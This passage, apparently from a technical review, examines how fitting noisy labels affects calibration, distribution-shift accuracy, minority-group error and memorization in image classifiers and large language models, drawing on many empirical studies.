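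Random labels provide a more direct test on new inputs, because there is no pattern to learn. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, gave the CIFAR-10 training images random labels and trained 20 convolutional networks on them from different starting weights. The networks' predictions came to agree almost perfectly on the training images. On test images, their confidence kept rising while their predictions agreed less, and accuracy stayed near chance (10 per cent).

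Attri and Guth found that, for any one test image, networks trained from different starting weights predicted each label equally often. Averaging the probabilities of many such networks would therefore lower the confidence towards 10 per cent, the correct value here. A single network's confidence mostly reflects how long it has trained, not how much its answer depends on its starting weights.

### Newer image models with better calibration

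Minderer and colleagues compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families and challenged the view that more accurate networks are generally worse calibrated. On ImageNet, vision transformers, MLP-Mixers and large pretrained ResNets (BiT) were both more accurate and better calibrated than older networks, even before temperature scaling. Within most families, larger models had slightly higher ECE but clearly lower error. For example, the larger of two vision transformers had an error of 11.8 per cent and an ECE of 0.017, while the smaller had an error of 19.4 per cent and an ECE of 0.010.

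These models were far from the end point that Carrell and colleagues found. If the best vision transformer had been fully confident on test images, its ECE would have been about 0.12. The comparison uses only test results, so it doesn't show whether the models fitted every training label. Many of them were first trained on as many as 300 million images, and some on even more, before being adapted to the 1.3 million images of ImageNet. They probably depended much less on repeated passes through a small data set than the networks of Carrell and colleagues did.

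Minderer and colleagues suggest that architecture is a major reason for the differences in calibration between model families. But Carrell and colleagues made a vision transformer badly overconfident by training it repeatedly on the same 10,000 images. Using a vision transformer therefore doesn't prevent overconfidence when the network interpolates a small data set.

The amount of pretraining data doesn't explain the good calibration either. After temperature scaling, a BiT model had an ECE of 0.0185 whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million or 300 million images. Before scaling, the effect of more pretraining data was inconsistent. A large pretraining set alone therefore doesn't imply good calibration. This doesn't contradict the result on fresh images, because all the BiT models were later trained on the same ImageNet images.

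Differences in ECE this small may matter little in practice. Minderer and colleagues considered a classifier that can give no answer when its confidence is low. A BiT model with 8 percentage points less error than another model, but an ECE 0.009 higher, had a lower total cost unless the classifier left more than about 70 per cent of inputs unanswered.

### Calibration on shifted inputs

Minderer and colleagues also tested the ImageNet models on images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and pixelation, at five levels of severity. Both classification error and ECE generally rose with severity. ECE rose more slowly for vision transformers and MLP-Mixers than for other families, and more slowly for larger models than for smaller ones. Larger models were slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on ordinary images but better calibrated under strong corruption. The more accurate models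 also tended to be better calibrated on newly collected photographs, on drawings and sculptures, and on images selected to be difficult.

Most models were slightly overconfident on ordinary images and became more so as the inputs moved further from the training distribution. Temperature scaling tuned on ordinary images didn't prevent this. The EfficientNet-NoisyStudent family was underconfident on ordinary images, which made its calibration seem to improve under corruption. After temperature scaling removed that bias, its ECE also rose with the severity of the corruption.

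These models may not interpolate, so they provide only indirect evidence about networks that do. A fully confident network's calibration error equals its error rate by definition, so a shift that raises its error from 10 to 40 per cent also raises its calibration error from 0.10 to 0.40. A temperature chosen on the source distribution would lower its average confidence to 90 per cent. If average confidence stayed the same on the target, where accuracy is 60 per cent, a gap of about 0.30 would remain.

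Nakkiran and Bansal found that, on test inputs from the training distribution, two networks trained on separate halves of the data agree about as often as each is right. Their rate of agreement therefore gives an estimate of accuracy without test labels. They note that this relation does not hold on inputs from other distributions, so comparing two networks is not a reliable substitute for confidence under shift.

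## Experiments on shifted data and subgroups

Adding random noise to test photographs lowers the accuracy of a linear interpolator, while blurring them can raise it, as the theory of covariate shift predicts. The theory closely matches the behavior of neural networks only when the inputs have more dimensions than there are training examples, which is unusual for image classifiers. Fitting label noise causes further errors when a feature that predicts the label in training becomes misleading at test time. Such features also lower accuracy on small subgroups, even when every label is correct.

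### Blurred and noisy photographs

Mallinar and colleagues fitted the minimum-norm interpolator to CIFAR-10 photographs of dogs and trucks. Each image has 3,072 pixel values and they trained on 500 to 2,000 images, so the model could fit every label. They tested it on CIFAR-10C, a version of the test set corrupted at five levels of severity.

Blur lowers the variance of the inputs, while random pixel noise raises it, proportionally most in the tail. If noise adds 0.01 to the variance in every direction, a direction with variance 1 gains only 1 per cent, but the variance of a tail direction that started at 0.0001 grows about 100-fold. Errors in the weights along that tail direction then count about 100 times as much, by the weighting identity.

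The results matched this prediction. The interpolator made fewer errors on blurred images than on unaltered ones, and more errors on noisy images. With no flipped labels and corruption of severity 3, Mallinar and colleagues report these excess classification errors:

| Training images | Pixel values per training image | Blurred | Noisy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6.1 | 25.2% | 31.3% | 6.1 points |
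| 2,000 | 1.5 | 30.3% | 46.7% | 16.4 points |

Guessing would give an error of about 50 per cent, so the model trained on 2,000 images is almost useless on noisy ones. It also does worse than the model trained on 500 images, despite having four times the data. Least squares is most sensitive to noise when the number of examples equals the number of dimensions, and the model with 2,000 examples and 3,072 dimensions is close to that point. Mallinar and colleagues conclude that overparameterization makes the interpolator more robust, but in this experiment they increased overparameterization by removing data, not by enlarging the model.

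None of these errors is close to zero, so the overfitting isn't benign. The damage occurs even without flipped labels, because a linear function of the pixels can't separate dogs from trucks perfectly, and the interpolator has to fit whatever the best linear function misses, much as it would fit label noise. The damage also occurs without interpolation. When Mallinar and colleagues fitted ordinary least squares to more images than there are pixel values, the model no longer fitted every label, but its accuracy on noisy images was still close to chance.

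They also applied blur and noise to the same images, which lowered the signal variances and raised the tail variances. With 500 training images this shift still reduced the error, but with 2,000 it increased it. The theory predicts this change, because a model with more spare dimensions per example is less sensitive to its tail. (In their text, Mallinar and colleagues call the 500-image case mildly overparameterized, but by their own definition it is the severely overparameterized one.)

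In a further test, they added noise to blurred images only in the 200 directions with the largest variance. This reversed the pattern, and the shift helped the less overparameterized model and hurt the more overparameterized one. The altered images had a larger total variance than the originals even where the error fell, so total variance alone doesn't determine whether a shift is harmful.

### Neural networks and input dimension

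Mallinar and colleagues trained fully connected ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 200 synthetic Gaussian examples until the networks fitted the noisy labels almost exactly. In the source distribution, the i-th variance was proportional to 1/(i ln³(i+1)). The variances fell faster in one target distribution, where the logarithm was raised to the power 4, and more slowly in the other, where the power was 2.

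With 2,000 input dimensions, the networks behaved like the linear interpolator. Their error was lower on the target with faster decay and higher on the one with slower decay. With 20 dimensions, both shifts raised the error, although faster decay raised it less. The pattern was the same with 512 and 2,048 hidden units per layer. The wider network has about 8 million weights for 200 examples, so having many more parameters than examples wasn't enough to make it follow the linear theory, and the inputs also had to have more dimensions than there were examples.

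Ordinary image classification resembles the case with few dimensions. Mallinar and colleagues trained a ResNet18, which has about 11.7 million parameters, on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images after flipping between 10 and 90 per cent of the labels. Both blur and noise raised its error, but blur raised it less. The linear theory ranks the two corruptions correctly but wrongly predicts that blur helps. One likely reason is that a convolutional network recognizes objects using fine detail, which blur removes, while the linear model gains little from that detail.

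### The relation between source and target accuracy

A distribution shift can lower every model's accuracy and still leave the better models ahead. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found that, across a wide range of models, accuracy on the target distribution rises nearly linearly with accuracy on the source distribution. The pattern held for variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images, wildlife photographs and a synthetic task of estimating an object's pose. It also held when they changed the architecture, training settings, training set size or length of training.

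If this relation holds for a given shift, the model with the best ordinary test accuracy also has the best accuracy after the shift. For example, if one model's accuracy falls from 90 to 70 per cent and another's from 95 to 76, both lose about 20 points, but the second remains better. If fitting noisy labels barely lowers a model's ordinary test accuracy, the model should then also lose little accuracy relative to other models after the shift.

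Miller and colleagues found that this correlation is weaker for some CIFAR-10C corruptions and for Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images. They also give a Gaussian model in which the strength of the correlation depends on how the shift changes the covariance of the inputs. This dependence agrees with the linear theory of covariate shift.

### Fitted label noise can reverse the relation

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that when networks fit noisy labels, those with higher source accuracy can have lower target accuracy. They tested this on two image data sets.

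The task in Colored MNIST is to tell whether a handwritten digit is less than 5. The experimenters flipped some labels at random and then coloured the digits. The colour matched the label in 35 per cent of one part of the training data, 70 per cent of another, and only 10 per cent of the target test images. The experimenters trained three-layer networks with 16 to 2,048 units per layer until the networks fitted every label. Source and target accuracy were positively correlated when there was little label noise, and negatively correlated when there was more.

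The other experiment used satellite images from five of the classes in the Functional Map of the World data set. In 90 per cent of the training images, the class matched a geographic region that the experimenters had paired with it. The target test images came from a later period and did not have this pairing. Sanyal and colleagues adapted about 400 pretrained networks to the task, with different architectures, widths, learning rates and weight penalties. They compared clean training labels with labels corrupted with probability 0.5:

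| Training labels | Fit to the training labels | Source and target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Exact | Positively correlated |
| Noisy | Exact | Negatively correlated |
| Noisy | Incomplete | Positively correlated, but less strongly |

The networks in the last row had stopped training early, had a stronger weight penalty or were narrower. Noisy labels weakened the correlation even in these networks, which did not interpolate, but reversed it only in networks that fitted every noisy label. When the experimenters removed the link between region and class but kept the label noise, the correlation was almost zero, so the reversal on this data set required both fitted label noise and a misleading feature.

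This noise rate is far above the 9 per cent of wrong labels that human annotators left in CIFAR-10, and the noise was artificial. A negative correlation also describes differences between models, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy any one model loses by fitting noise. The experiment is good evidence that source accuracy can become misleading for choosing a model, but it doesn't show how often this happens with ordinary labels.

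#### The conditions for a reversal

Sanyal and colleagues explain the reversal with a linear classifier whose inputs have a few signal features and many nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the label. As in the earlier linear theory, the classifier fits flipped labels by giving weight to the nuisance features, so a shift in those features can cause errors.

Suppose that the classifier uses m nuisance features, with weights whose absolute values lie between τ and M. The shift moves each of these features by an independent random amount with mean νᵢ and a spread of at most σ. Let

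γ = −(Σ ŵᵢνᵢ)/(Σ |ŵᵢ|), with both sums over these m features

measure how strongly the shift pushes against the weights. If an input has a positive score s below mτγ, the shift changes its predicted class with probability at least

1 − exp(−(mτγ − s)²/(2mσ²M²))

For example, suppose all the nuisance weights are 0.1 in absolute value and the shift moves each feature by about 0.25 in the harmful direction. With 50 such features, the score falls by about 1.25, so an input with a score of 2 keeps its predicted class. With 100 features, the score falls by about 2.5 and the predicted class changes.

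More training data can increase m. In simulations with one signal feature, 299 nuisance features and 20 per cent of labels flipped, larger training sets raised source accuracy but lowered target accuracy. The larger sets contained more wrong labels, and the classifier used more nuisance features to fit them. Without label noise, more data improved both.

However, the condition on γ is strict. In the simulations, Sanyal and colleagues chose the shift after training and moved every nuisance feature against the sign of its fitted weight. Such a shift resembles an adversarial attack more than a natural change in the data. When they varied the angle between the shift and the most harmful direction, the reversal was clear below 45 degrees and gradually disappeared towards 90 degrees. A random direction among 299 features is usually within a few degrees of 90.

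They argue that natural shifts are unlikely to be exactly perpendicular to the weights and that a slight alignment is enough for their bound. But a slight alignment gives a small γ, and the bound then covers only inputs with low scores or classifiers that use many nuisance features. Strong alignment is more plausible when there is a misleading feature. If a network has learned to associate a region with a class and that association disappears, the shift directly opposes what the network learned. This probably explains why the satellite experiment needed the link between region and class.

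### Model size and minority groups

The experiments on minority groups added no label noise. Sagawa and colleagues used two image tasks in which one attribute predicts the label for most of the training data but not for all of it:

- CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to recognize blond hair. Blond hair is much more common among the women, and blond men make up less than 1 per cent of the training images.
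- Waterbirds contains photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear in front of water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

For CelebA, they trained ResNet10 networks and multiplied the width by up to 96. For Waterbirds, they used a fixed pretrained network to describe each image, passed the description through up to 10,000 random ReLU units, and trained a logistic classifier on the result. They compared ordinary training with reweighting by group. The worst-group test errors were:

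| Training | CelebA, best small model | CelebA, large models | Waterbirds, best small model | Waterbirds, large models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | above 50% | above 50% | about 44% | about 44% |
| Reweighted | 25.6% | above 60% | 26.6% | 42.4% or more |

Larger models had lower average error under both kinds of training. With ordinary training, average error fell to 4.6 per cent on CelebA and 4.2 per cent on Waterbirds, so someone who looked only at the average would have chosen the largest models.

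The best reweighted models were too small to fit every label, with worst-group training errors of 12.4 per cent on CelebA and 17.7 per cent on Waterbirds. The large models had no training errors in any group but misclassified many new images from the smallest groups. This matches the theoretical result that loss weights stop mattering once a classifier can fit all the labels and trains for long enough.

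Sagawa and colleagues restored much of the benefit of reweighting by increasing the weight penalty until large models no longer fitted every label. This lowered worst-group error but raised average error. A smaller model still had the lowest worst-group error on CelebA, but larger models did better on Waterbirds under the strong penalty, at least up to the largest size tested.

Subsampling the majority worked better, although it left only 3.4 per cent of the CelebA images and 4.6 per cent of the Waterbirds images. With subsampling, larger models had lower worst-group error as well as lower average error. On CelebA, a large model trained this way had a worst-group error of 15.1 per cent and an average error of 11.1 per cent. The best small reweighted model had almost the same average error, 11.3 per cent, but a worst-group error of 25.6 per cent.

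A large model can therefore fit all its training labels and still do fairly well on the minority group. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) gives theoretical support by proving that discarding data to balance the groups lowers the worst-group error of a maximum-margin classifier when the data have heavy tails.

### Why studies of model size disagree

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) found in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* that larger models did no worse on minority groups, and sometimes did better. They trained ResNet, VGG and MobileNet image networks on Waterbirds and two versions of CelebA, and BERT language models on MultiNLI, until training accuracy was close to 100 per cent. In MultiNLI, the model must judge how one sentence relates logically to another. Words such as "never" often but not always signal a contradiction, so they can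 mislead the model.

The result depended on pretraining:

| Starting weights | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Larger models better | Little change | Larger models better |
| Random | Little change | Little change | Little change |

On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet152 had a worst-group error about 18 per cent lower than a pretrained ResNet18.

These findings are consistent with those of Sagawa and colleagues, because Pham and colleagues used ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues also found that, without reweighting, size made little difference to worst-group error, which was high in small and large models alike. Reweighting helps small models, but this benefit disappears once models are large enough to fit every label. Pham and colleagues repeated the experiment with random units on Waterbirds under ordinary training and found that worst-group error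 fell at first, then levelled off at around 50 per cent.

The two studies also cover different ranges of model size. Even a ResNet18 has millions of parameters for 4,795 Waterbirds images, so most of Pham and colleagues' networks could already fit all their training labels. Their comparison mainly shows the effect of enlarging networks that already interpolate. Sagawa and colleagues started with models too small to interpolate, and their largest increases in worst-group error came from making the models just large enough to do so.

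Pretraining probably explains why larger models sometimes did better. A larger pretrained network usually starts with better features as well as more parameters, and networks that started from random weights did not improve with size. Pham and colleagues left the effect of pretraining itself to future work.

Worst-group error can be high even when it gets no worse. In their experiments, ordinary training gave worst-group errors of 60.5 per cent on Waterbirds and 41.6 per cent on one CelebA task. For comparison, they cite errors of 15.4 and 11.7 per cent for group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which trains on whichever group currently has the highest loss. They recommend larger pretrained models only when nobody has recorded the groups.

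Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) report in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* that balancing classes or groups, by subsampling or reweighting, does as well as more elaborate methods. This seems to conflict with the failure of reweighting that Sagawa and colleagues observed in large models, but those models had reached zero training error with little or no weight penalty. Idrissi and colleagues also find that group labels matter most for choosing between models, and less during training. Someone who measures each group's accuracy on held-out data can choose a training length or weight penalty at which reweighting still has an effect.

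### Misleading features and memorization

In simulations by Sagawa and colleagues with 3,000 synthetic examples, larger models had higher worst-group error only when the data contained the misleading feature. With the feature present, reweighted models had a worst-group error of 28.5 per cent at the best small size and about 55 per cent at large sizes. When the researchers replaced the feature with noise centred on zero and kept everything else the same, a model large enough to interpolate had the lowest worst-group error.

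Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, instead kept the misleading feature and removed the means of memorizing. In their simulation, a core feature determines the label, and a misleading feature agrees with the label in 90 per cent of training examples but only half of test examples. The model learns the misleading feature first because its scale is larger. Each input may also contain random features that identify that example.

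Without the random features, the model eventually has to use the core feature to fit the remaining 10 per cent of the training data, and it classifies new minority examples correctly. With them, it memorizes those examples instead. This brings the training loss to zero, which removes the training signal for learning the core feature, so the model fails on new minority examples. Bayat and colleagues prove a version of this for linear models in which predictions on new inputs come to follow the misleading feature alone. Accuracy on a balanced test set is then 50 per cent, despite perfect training accuracy.

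They conclude that misleading features do harm mainly when a model can also memorize. This conclusion depends on the core feature predicting the label perfectly. If the core feature is noisy, as in Sagawa and colleagues' linear example, the classifier with the lowest average error also relies on the misleading feature, whether or not it can memorize. Small models trained in the ordinary way on CelebA and Waterbirds have high worst-group error, which suggests that real images are closer to the noisy case.

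Bayat and colleagues propose memorization-aware training, which estimates how well a model could predict each training label without having seen it. Two auxiliary networks train on different halves of the data, and each predicts class probabilities for the other half. After these probabilities are calibrated, the main network adds their logarithms to its own class scores during training. If an example's true class has a calibrated probability of 0.1, this lowers that class's score by 2.3, so the network has to learn more about the example to reach the same loss.

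With group labels available for choosing between models but not for training, they report these results, given here as errors:

| Data set | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, memorization-aware | Average, ordinary training | Average, memorization-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 27.4% | 11.9% | 2.7% | 9.6% |
| CelebA | 52.8% | 9.5% | 4.4% | 7.6% |
| MultiNLI | 32.1% | 25.4% | 17.6% | 20.6% |
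| CivilComments (online comments) | 30.5% | 26.0% | 16.9% | 15.7% |

Worst-group error fell on all four data sets, while average error rose on three of them. The method's worst-group error was slightly lower than group DRO's on each data set, even though group DRO uses group labels in training. On Waterbirds, two other methods had even lower worst-group error.

The table also shows that the training procedure matters a lot even when the objective stays the same. Ordinary training on Waterbirds has a worst-group error of 27.4 per cent here, less than half the 60.5 per cent that Pham and colleagues report for networks trained to convergence. The networks may differ in other ways, but the gap is consistent with Idrissi and colleagues' finding that it is important to choose between models by group accuracy.

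Early stopping may also account for part of the method's success. Kini and colleagues proved that adding a constant to an example's score does not change the direction that a linear classifier eventually reaches on separable data. Bayat and colleagues stop training when worst-group accuracy on held-out data no longer improves, which can happen before the adjustment loses its influence. Their results therefore show that the full procedure protects minorities, but not that the protection would remain if the network were trained until it fit every label.

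## How far the results apply to current large models

A large language model doesn't interpolate most of its pretraining text, so theorems about interpolating predictors don't apply directly to pretraining. A model can come close to interpolating passages that occur many times. It can also come close during fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller data set for a particular purpose. Heavily fine-tuned models show some of the problems the theory predicts, but experimenters have rarely controlled whether a large model fits the noise in its data.

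### Storage capacity and pretraining text

A language model is trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it, so the training label is the token that follows. Few of these labels are wrong, but many are unpredictable, because most sentences can continue in several ways. This unpredictability acts as label noise. To interpolate, a model would have to store everything about the text that it can't predict.

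Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much transformers can store by training models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on random token sequences, which contain no pattern to learn. They defined the amount memorized as the information in the sequences minus the information still needed to reconstruct them with the model's help. As they added data, this amount levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.78 bits per parameter for another family of transformers, so the figure depends on the model and the training.

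Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per token. If each token contained two unpredictable bits, interpolation would take 30 trillion bits, about 1,000 times the model's capacity. The capacity estimate extrapolates from much smaller models, but even if it were far too low, the model still couldn't interpolate. The model also isn't overparameterized, since it has nearly 1,900 training tokens per parameter.

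An interpolating model would also have a much lower loss on its training text than on new text. Morris and colleagues fitted a formula for how well an observer can use the loss to distinguish training text from new text. It predicts results no better than guessing above about 100 tokens per parameter. They checked the formula on models with 125 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and measured scores of 0.53 and 0.55 where it predicted 0.55 (0.5 is guessing), and 0.66 and 0.71 where it predicted 0.75. The formula is therefore rough in the middle range but accurate near chance, the range that matters for large models. It describes average passages in text without duplicates.

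### Passages that occur many times

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, inserted chosen passages into the pretraining text of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They randomized which passages to insert and how often, up to 256 times. Memorization increased with the number of copies and the size of the model, and decreased when the rest of the training text grew from 100 billion to 500 billion tokens. When the smaller corpus contained 16 copies of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model could fill in a missing personal detail with close to 100 per cent accuracy if the prompt supplied the rest. A single copy raised accuracy on some test questions.

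The models' general benchmark results didn't get worse, but accuracy fell on inputs similar to some memorized examples. WinoGrande tests models on paired sentences where a small change of wording changes the right answer. Models that had seen one sentence of a pair in training did worse on the other than on entirely new sentences. They had probably learned to repeat the memorized answer, much as an interpolating classifier gives the wrong label near a mislabelled example. Because the insertions were random, this is good evidence that memorization caused the errors. The memorized answers were correct, though, so the experiment measures the harm from fitting particular examples rather than from fitting noise.

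### Several passes over the same text

Developers may repeat more of their pretraining data as new text becomes scarce. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, trained small language models with repeated passes over 10 million to 100 million tokens. Training loss kept falling, but loss on held-out text was lowest after about 9 to 14 passes and then rose. Larger models reached this minimum sooner. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), held-out loss was lowest at pass 16 of 100 and later rose well above its level after the first pass. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) reports no overfitting with 4 passes and clear overfitting with 128.

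By the standard of log loss, this overfitting isn't benign. But it doesn't show that fitted noise is the cause. Yang and colleagues analyse a random features model in which the late rise occurs even without label noise, when the number of parameters equals the number of examples. The part of the error that grows is the part that differs between models with different random features. Averaging E such models gives an error of

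(shared error) + (individual error − shared error)/E

If one model's error is 1.0 and the shared part is 0.6, averaging four models reduces the error to 0.7. Averaging also reduced the late rise in the language models studied.

A moderate number of passes over the same data can help. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) describes continued pretraining on a limited amount of mathematical text, where 30 passes gave better accuracy than one. With too many passes, accuracy declined as held-out loss began to rise.

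### Fine-tuning until the model fits every token

Large models have enough capacity to interpolate their fine-tuning data, because these data sets are much smaller than those used for pretraining. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with 4 billion to 8 billion parameters on written-out solutions to problems. They kept the number of training updates at 51,200 while using fewer distinct examples and repeating each one more often. In the table, "fit" is the share of training tokens that the model ranks as the most likely next token, and accuracy is the average on two mathematics competitions and a set of graduate-level science questions.

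| Passes | Examples | Olmo3-7B fit | Olmo3-7B accuracy | Qwen3-4B fit | Qwen3-4B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 75.7% | 17.2% | 76.6% | 8.4% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 84.1% | 27.6% | 88.5% | 21.8% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 98.0% | 38.5% | 99.9% | 25.7% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 100.0% | 38.8% | 100.0% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 100.0% | 38.4% | 100.0% | 12.4% |

Olmo3-7B kept its accuracy after fitting essentially every token, while Qwen3-4B lost more than half of its peak accuracy. Olmo's loss on held-out solutions rose throughout, and its predictions became more confident. Overfitting can therefore increase log loss without reducing accuracy, as in the theory of calibration. Accuracy improved partly because the model learned to finish its outputs before the length limit. It did so for 24 per cent of outputs after one pass, compared with 89 per cent after 32 passes.

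Kopiczko and colleagues also fine-tuned Olmo3-7B on solutions with wrong final answers. After 16 passes, it scored 40.0 per cent on one competition, compared with 37.3 per cent after training on correct solutions, and the wrong solutions did no serious harm on the other two tests. This resembles benign fitting of noise, but unlike randomly flipped labels, the wrong solutions came from harder problems and may contain many correct steps. The comparison also covers only accuracy.

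Most of the published recipes that Kopiczko and colleagues list use far fewer passes. Olmo 3's developers made two passes over more than 2 million examples, and DeepSeek-R1's made two or three. In the table, models are still well short of interpolation after four passes. But LIMO uses 15 passes over a small set, which probably brings the model close to interpolation. *Beyond Temperature* (2026) links near-zero training loss in fine-tuning to benign overfitting, but offers this as an interpretation and does not test it with noisy labels.

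### Longer fine-tuning at similar test accuracy

*Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* comes closest to measuring the hidden costs of near-interpolation in a large model. It compares two checkpoints of Llama-3.1-8B, after 3 and 10 passes over 100,000 mathematics examples:

| Measure | 3 passes | 10 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the main test | 75.6% | 76.4% |
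| Same test, with a neutral sentence added to the prompt | 74.1% | 72.4% |
| Average accuracy on six other test sets | 60.2% | 58.1% |
| Calibration error | 0.145 | 0.204 |

Someone who looked only at the main test would choose the second checkpoint, which is worse on every other measure except accuracy on one of the six other test sets. The accuracy differences are small. The calibration figures use the average probability of all the tokens in a solution as its confidence, which isn't quite the same as confidence in the final answer.

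The comparison varies the number of passes, not the noise. Longer training moves the model further from its pretrained weights, which could reduce accuracy on other test sets even if the training data contained no noise. A second experiment partly separates the two effects by giving less weight to tokens that the model already predicts confidently. After 10 passes of this training, accuracy on the main test was again 76.4 per cent, but average accuracy on the other sets was 60.9 per cent instead of 58.1. Long training therefore doesn't have to cause the drop in accuracy, and the likelier cause is how strongly training pushes the model towards the exact wording of its examples.

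### Wrong labels in fine-tuning data

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) varies the noise directly. For one task, judging whether a review is positive or negative, it gives these accuracies:

| Model | No flipped labels | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
| Qwen2 (0.5 billion) | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
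| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

These scores can't show whether a model fitted the wrong labels. If a model reproduced the training label frequencies on new inputs, as Nakkiran and Bansal found in image networks, its accuracy would be about 70 per cent with 30 per cent noise and 60 per cent with 40 per cent noise. Llama-2 scored far above both figures, so it either ignored most of the wrong labels or fitted them with little effect on new reviews. Only the second would be benign overfitting. Qwen2's score at 40 per cent noise is close to the 60 per cent expected from reproducing label frequencies, but a failure to learn the task could produce a similar score.

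The results are also erratic. On a question-answering task, Llama-2 scored 52.2 with 30 per cent of answers replaced but 73.9 with 40 per cent. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) notes that the comparison doesn't vary the structure of the label noise. That structure may matter, since human errors harmed image classifiers less than random ones did.

*Reason to Rote* (2025) studies small language models that memorize noisy labels, and calls this memorization benign. One model mostly kept the mechanism it had learned for the task and shifted its internal activations slightly to fit the wrong labels. The paper uses small models and simple data because memorization and generalization are hard to separate in real data sets.

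### Adversarial robustness and model size

Larger language models aren't consistently more robust. *FLUKE* (2025) measures how often small changes to mathematics problems cause failures in three Llama-3.1 models. Averaged over 11 kinds of change, the figure is 10.4 per cent for the model with 8 billion parameters, 3.8 per cent for 70 billion and 5.5 per cent for 405 billion. Most of the improvement is on spelling, grammar and other surface changes. For negation, the figures are 22, 17 and 18 per cent. The kinds of change are fixed, so these figures probably understate how often an adversary could cause failures by searching for the worst change.

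Studies of deliberate attacks also give mixed results. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares reward models, which score the quality of a response, at 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The 3-billion model was generally the most robust, and one kind of attack succeeded more often as size increased. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025), vulnerability before fine-tuning fell with size in the BERT and RoBERTa families but rose in GPT-2. Fine-tuning increased vulnerability less in the larger models of each family. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that robustness improves more steadily with size in image models, but it tests robustness to a mixture of random changes and image corruptions.

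Adversarial training has a clearer effect. *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) tests models that find relevant documents by comparing numerical representations of texts. Adversarial training improved these models' adversarial robustness at every model size and data size. It also made the trend with size smooth, whereas robustness followed no regular trend without it.

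None of these comparisons tests how much harm fitting noise does. Models of different sizes can also differ in their pretraining, their representations and how closely they fit the fine-tuning data. Adversarial training might help by preventing a model from memorizing noise, as it partly did on handwritten digits, but it also changes which features the model relies on. The language results all come from text models, so they may not apply to models that combine images and text.

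### Confidence after fine-tuning and preference training

Pretrained language models tend to be well calibrated, but become less so when developers adapt them for conversation. OpenAI reported this pattern for GPT-4 in 2023. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models typically become overconfident after preference training, which teaches a model to give the responses that people prefer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) finds that models trained to follow instructions are significantly worse calibrated than their base models, whatever the conversation format.

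The good calibration of pretrained models fits the theory, because they minimize log loss on text that is mostly new to them, like the image network that Carrell and colleagues trained on fresh images. The overconfidence that appears after preference training is weak evidence about interpolation, because this training changes the objective as well as the data. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* attributes the overconfidence to preference collapse, in which the model concentrates too heavily on preferred responses. Annotators often disagree about preferences, so fitting their individual choices could also contribute, but comparing a model before and after preference training can't separate that effect from the change of objective. The paper also reports that fine-tuning on knowledge from the relevant field reduces the overconfidence.

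Ordinary fine-tuning has less predictable effects. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tests 12 confidence measures on six models and three tasks, which gives 216 combinations. Fine-tuning made the measure worse in 112 of them and better in 104. A measure counts as better if it ranks good outputs above bad ones more reliably, so a model could do well on this test and still be far too confident. The nearly even split may also be partly an artefact, because average token probability and average token entropy have nearly equal and opposite results (0.209 and −0.208 for one translation model), as they would if the analysis treated entropy, a measure of uncertainty, as a measure of confidence.

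The same experiments vary the number of passes and training examples, but not the noise. Over ten passes, the ranking score (1 is perfect, 0 is random) fell by as much as 0.29 from one pass to the next. The length of fine-tuning therefore affects confidence, but the experiments don't show that fitted noise is the cause.

### An experiment that would isolate fitted noise

No published study seems to isolate the harm caused by interpolation in a large model. Such a study would fine-tune two copies of one pretrained model on the same inputs, after the experimenters had flipped a known share of the labels. One copy would train until it fitted every label, including the flipped ones. The other would train for the same number of updates without fitting the flipped labels. The experimenters could do this by removing the flipped examples from the loss after the first pass, so that the effect of fitting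 noise would not be confused with the effect of training longer.

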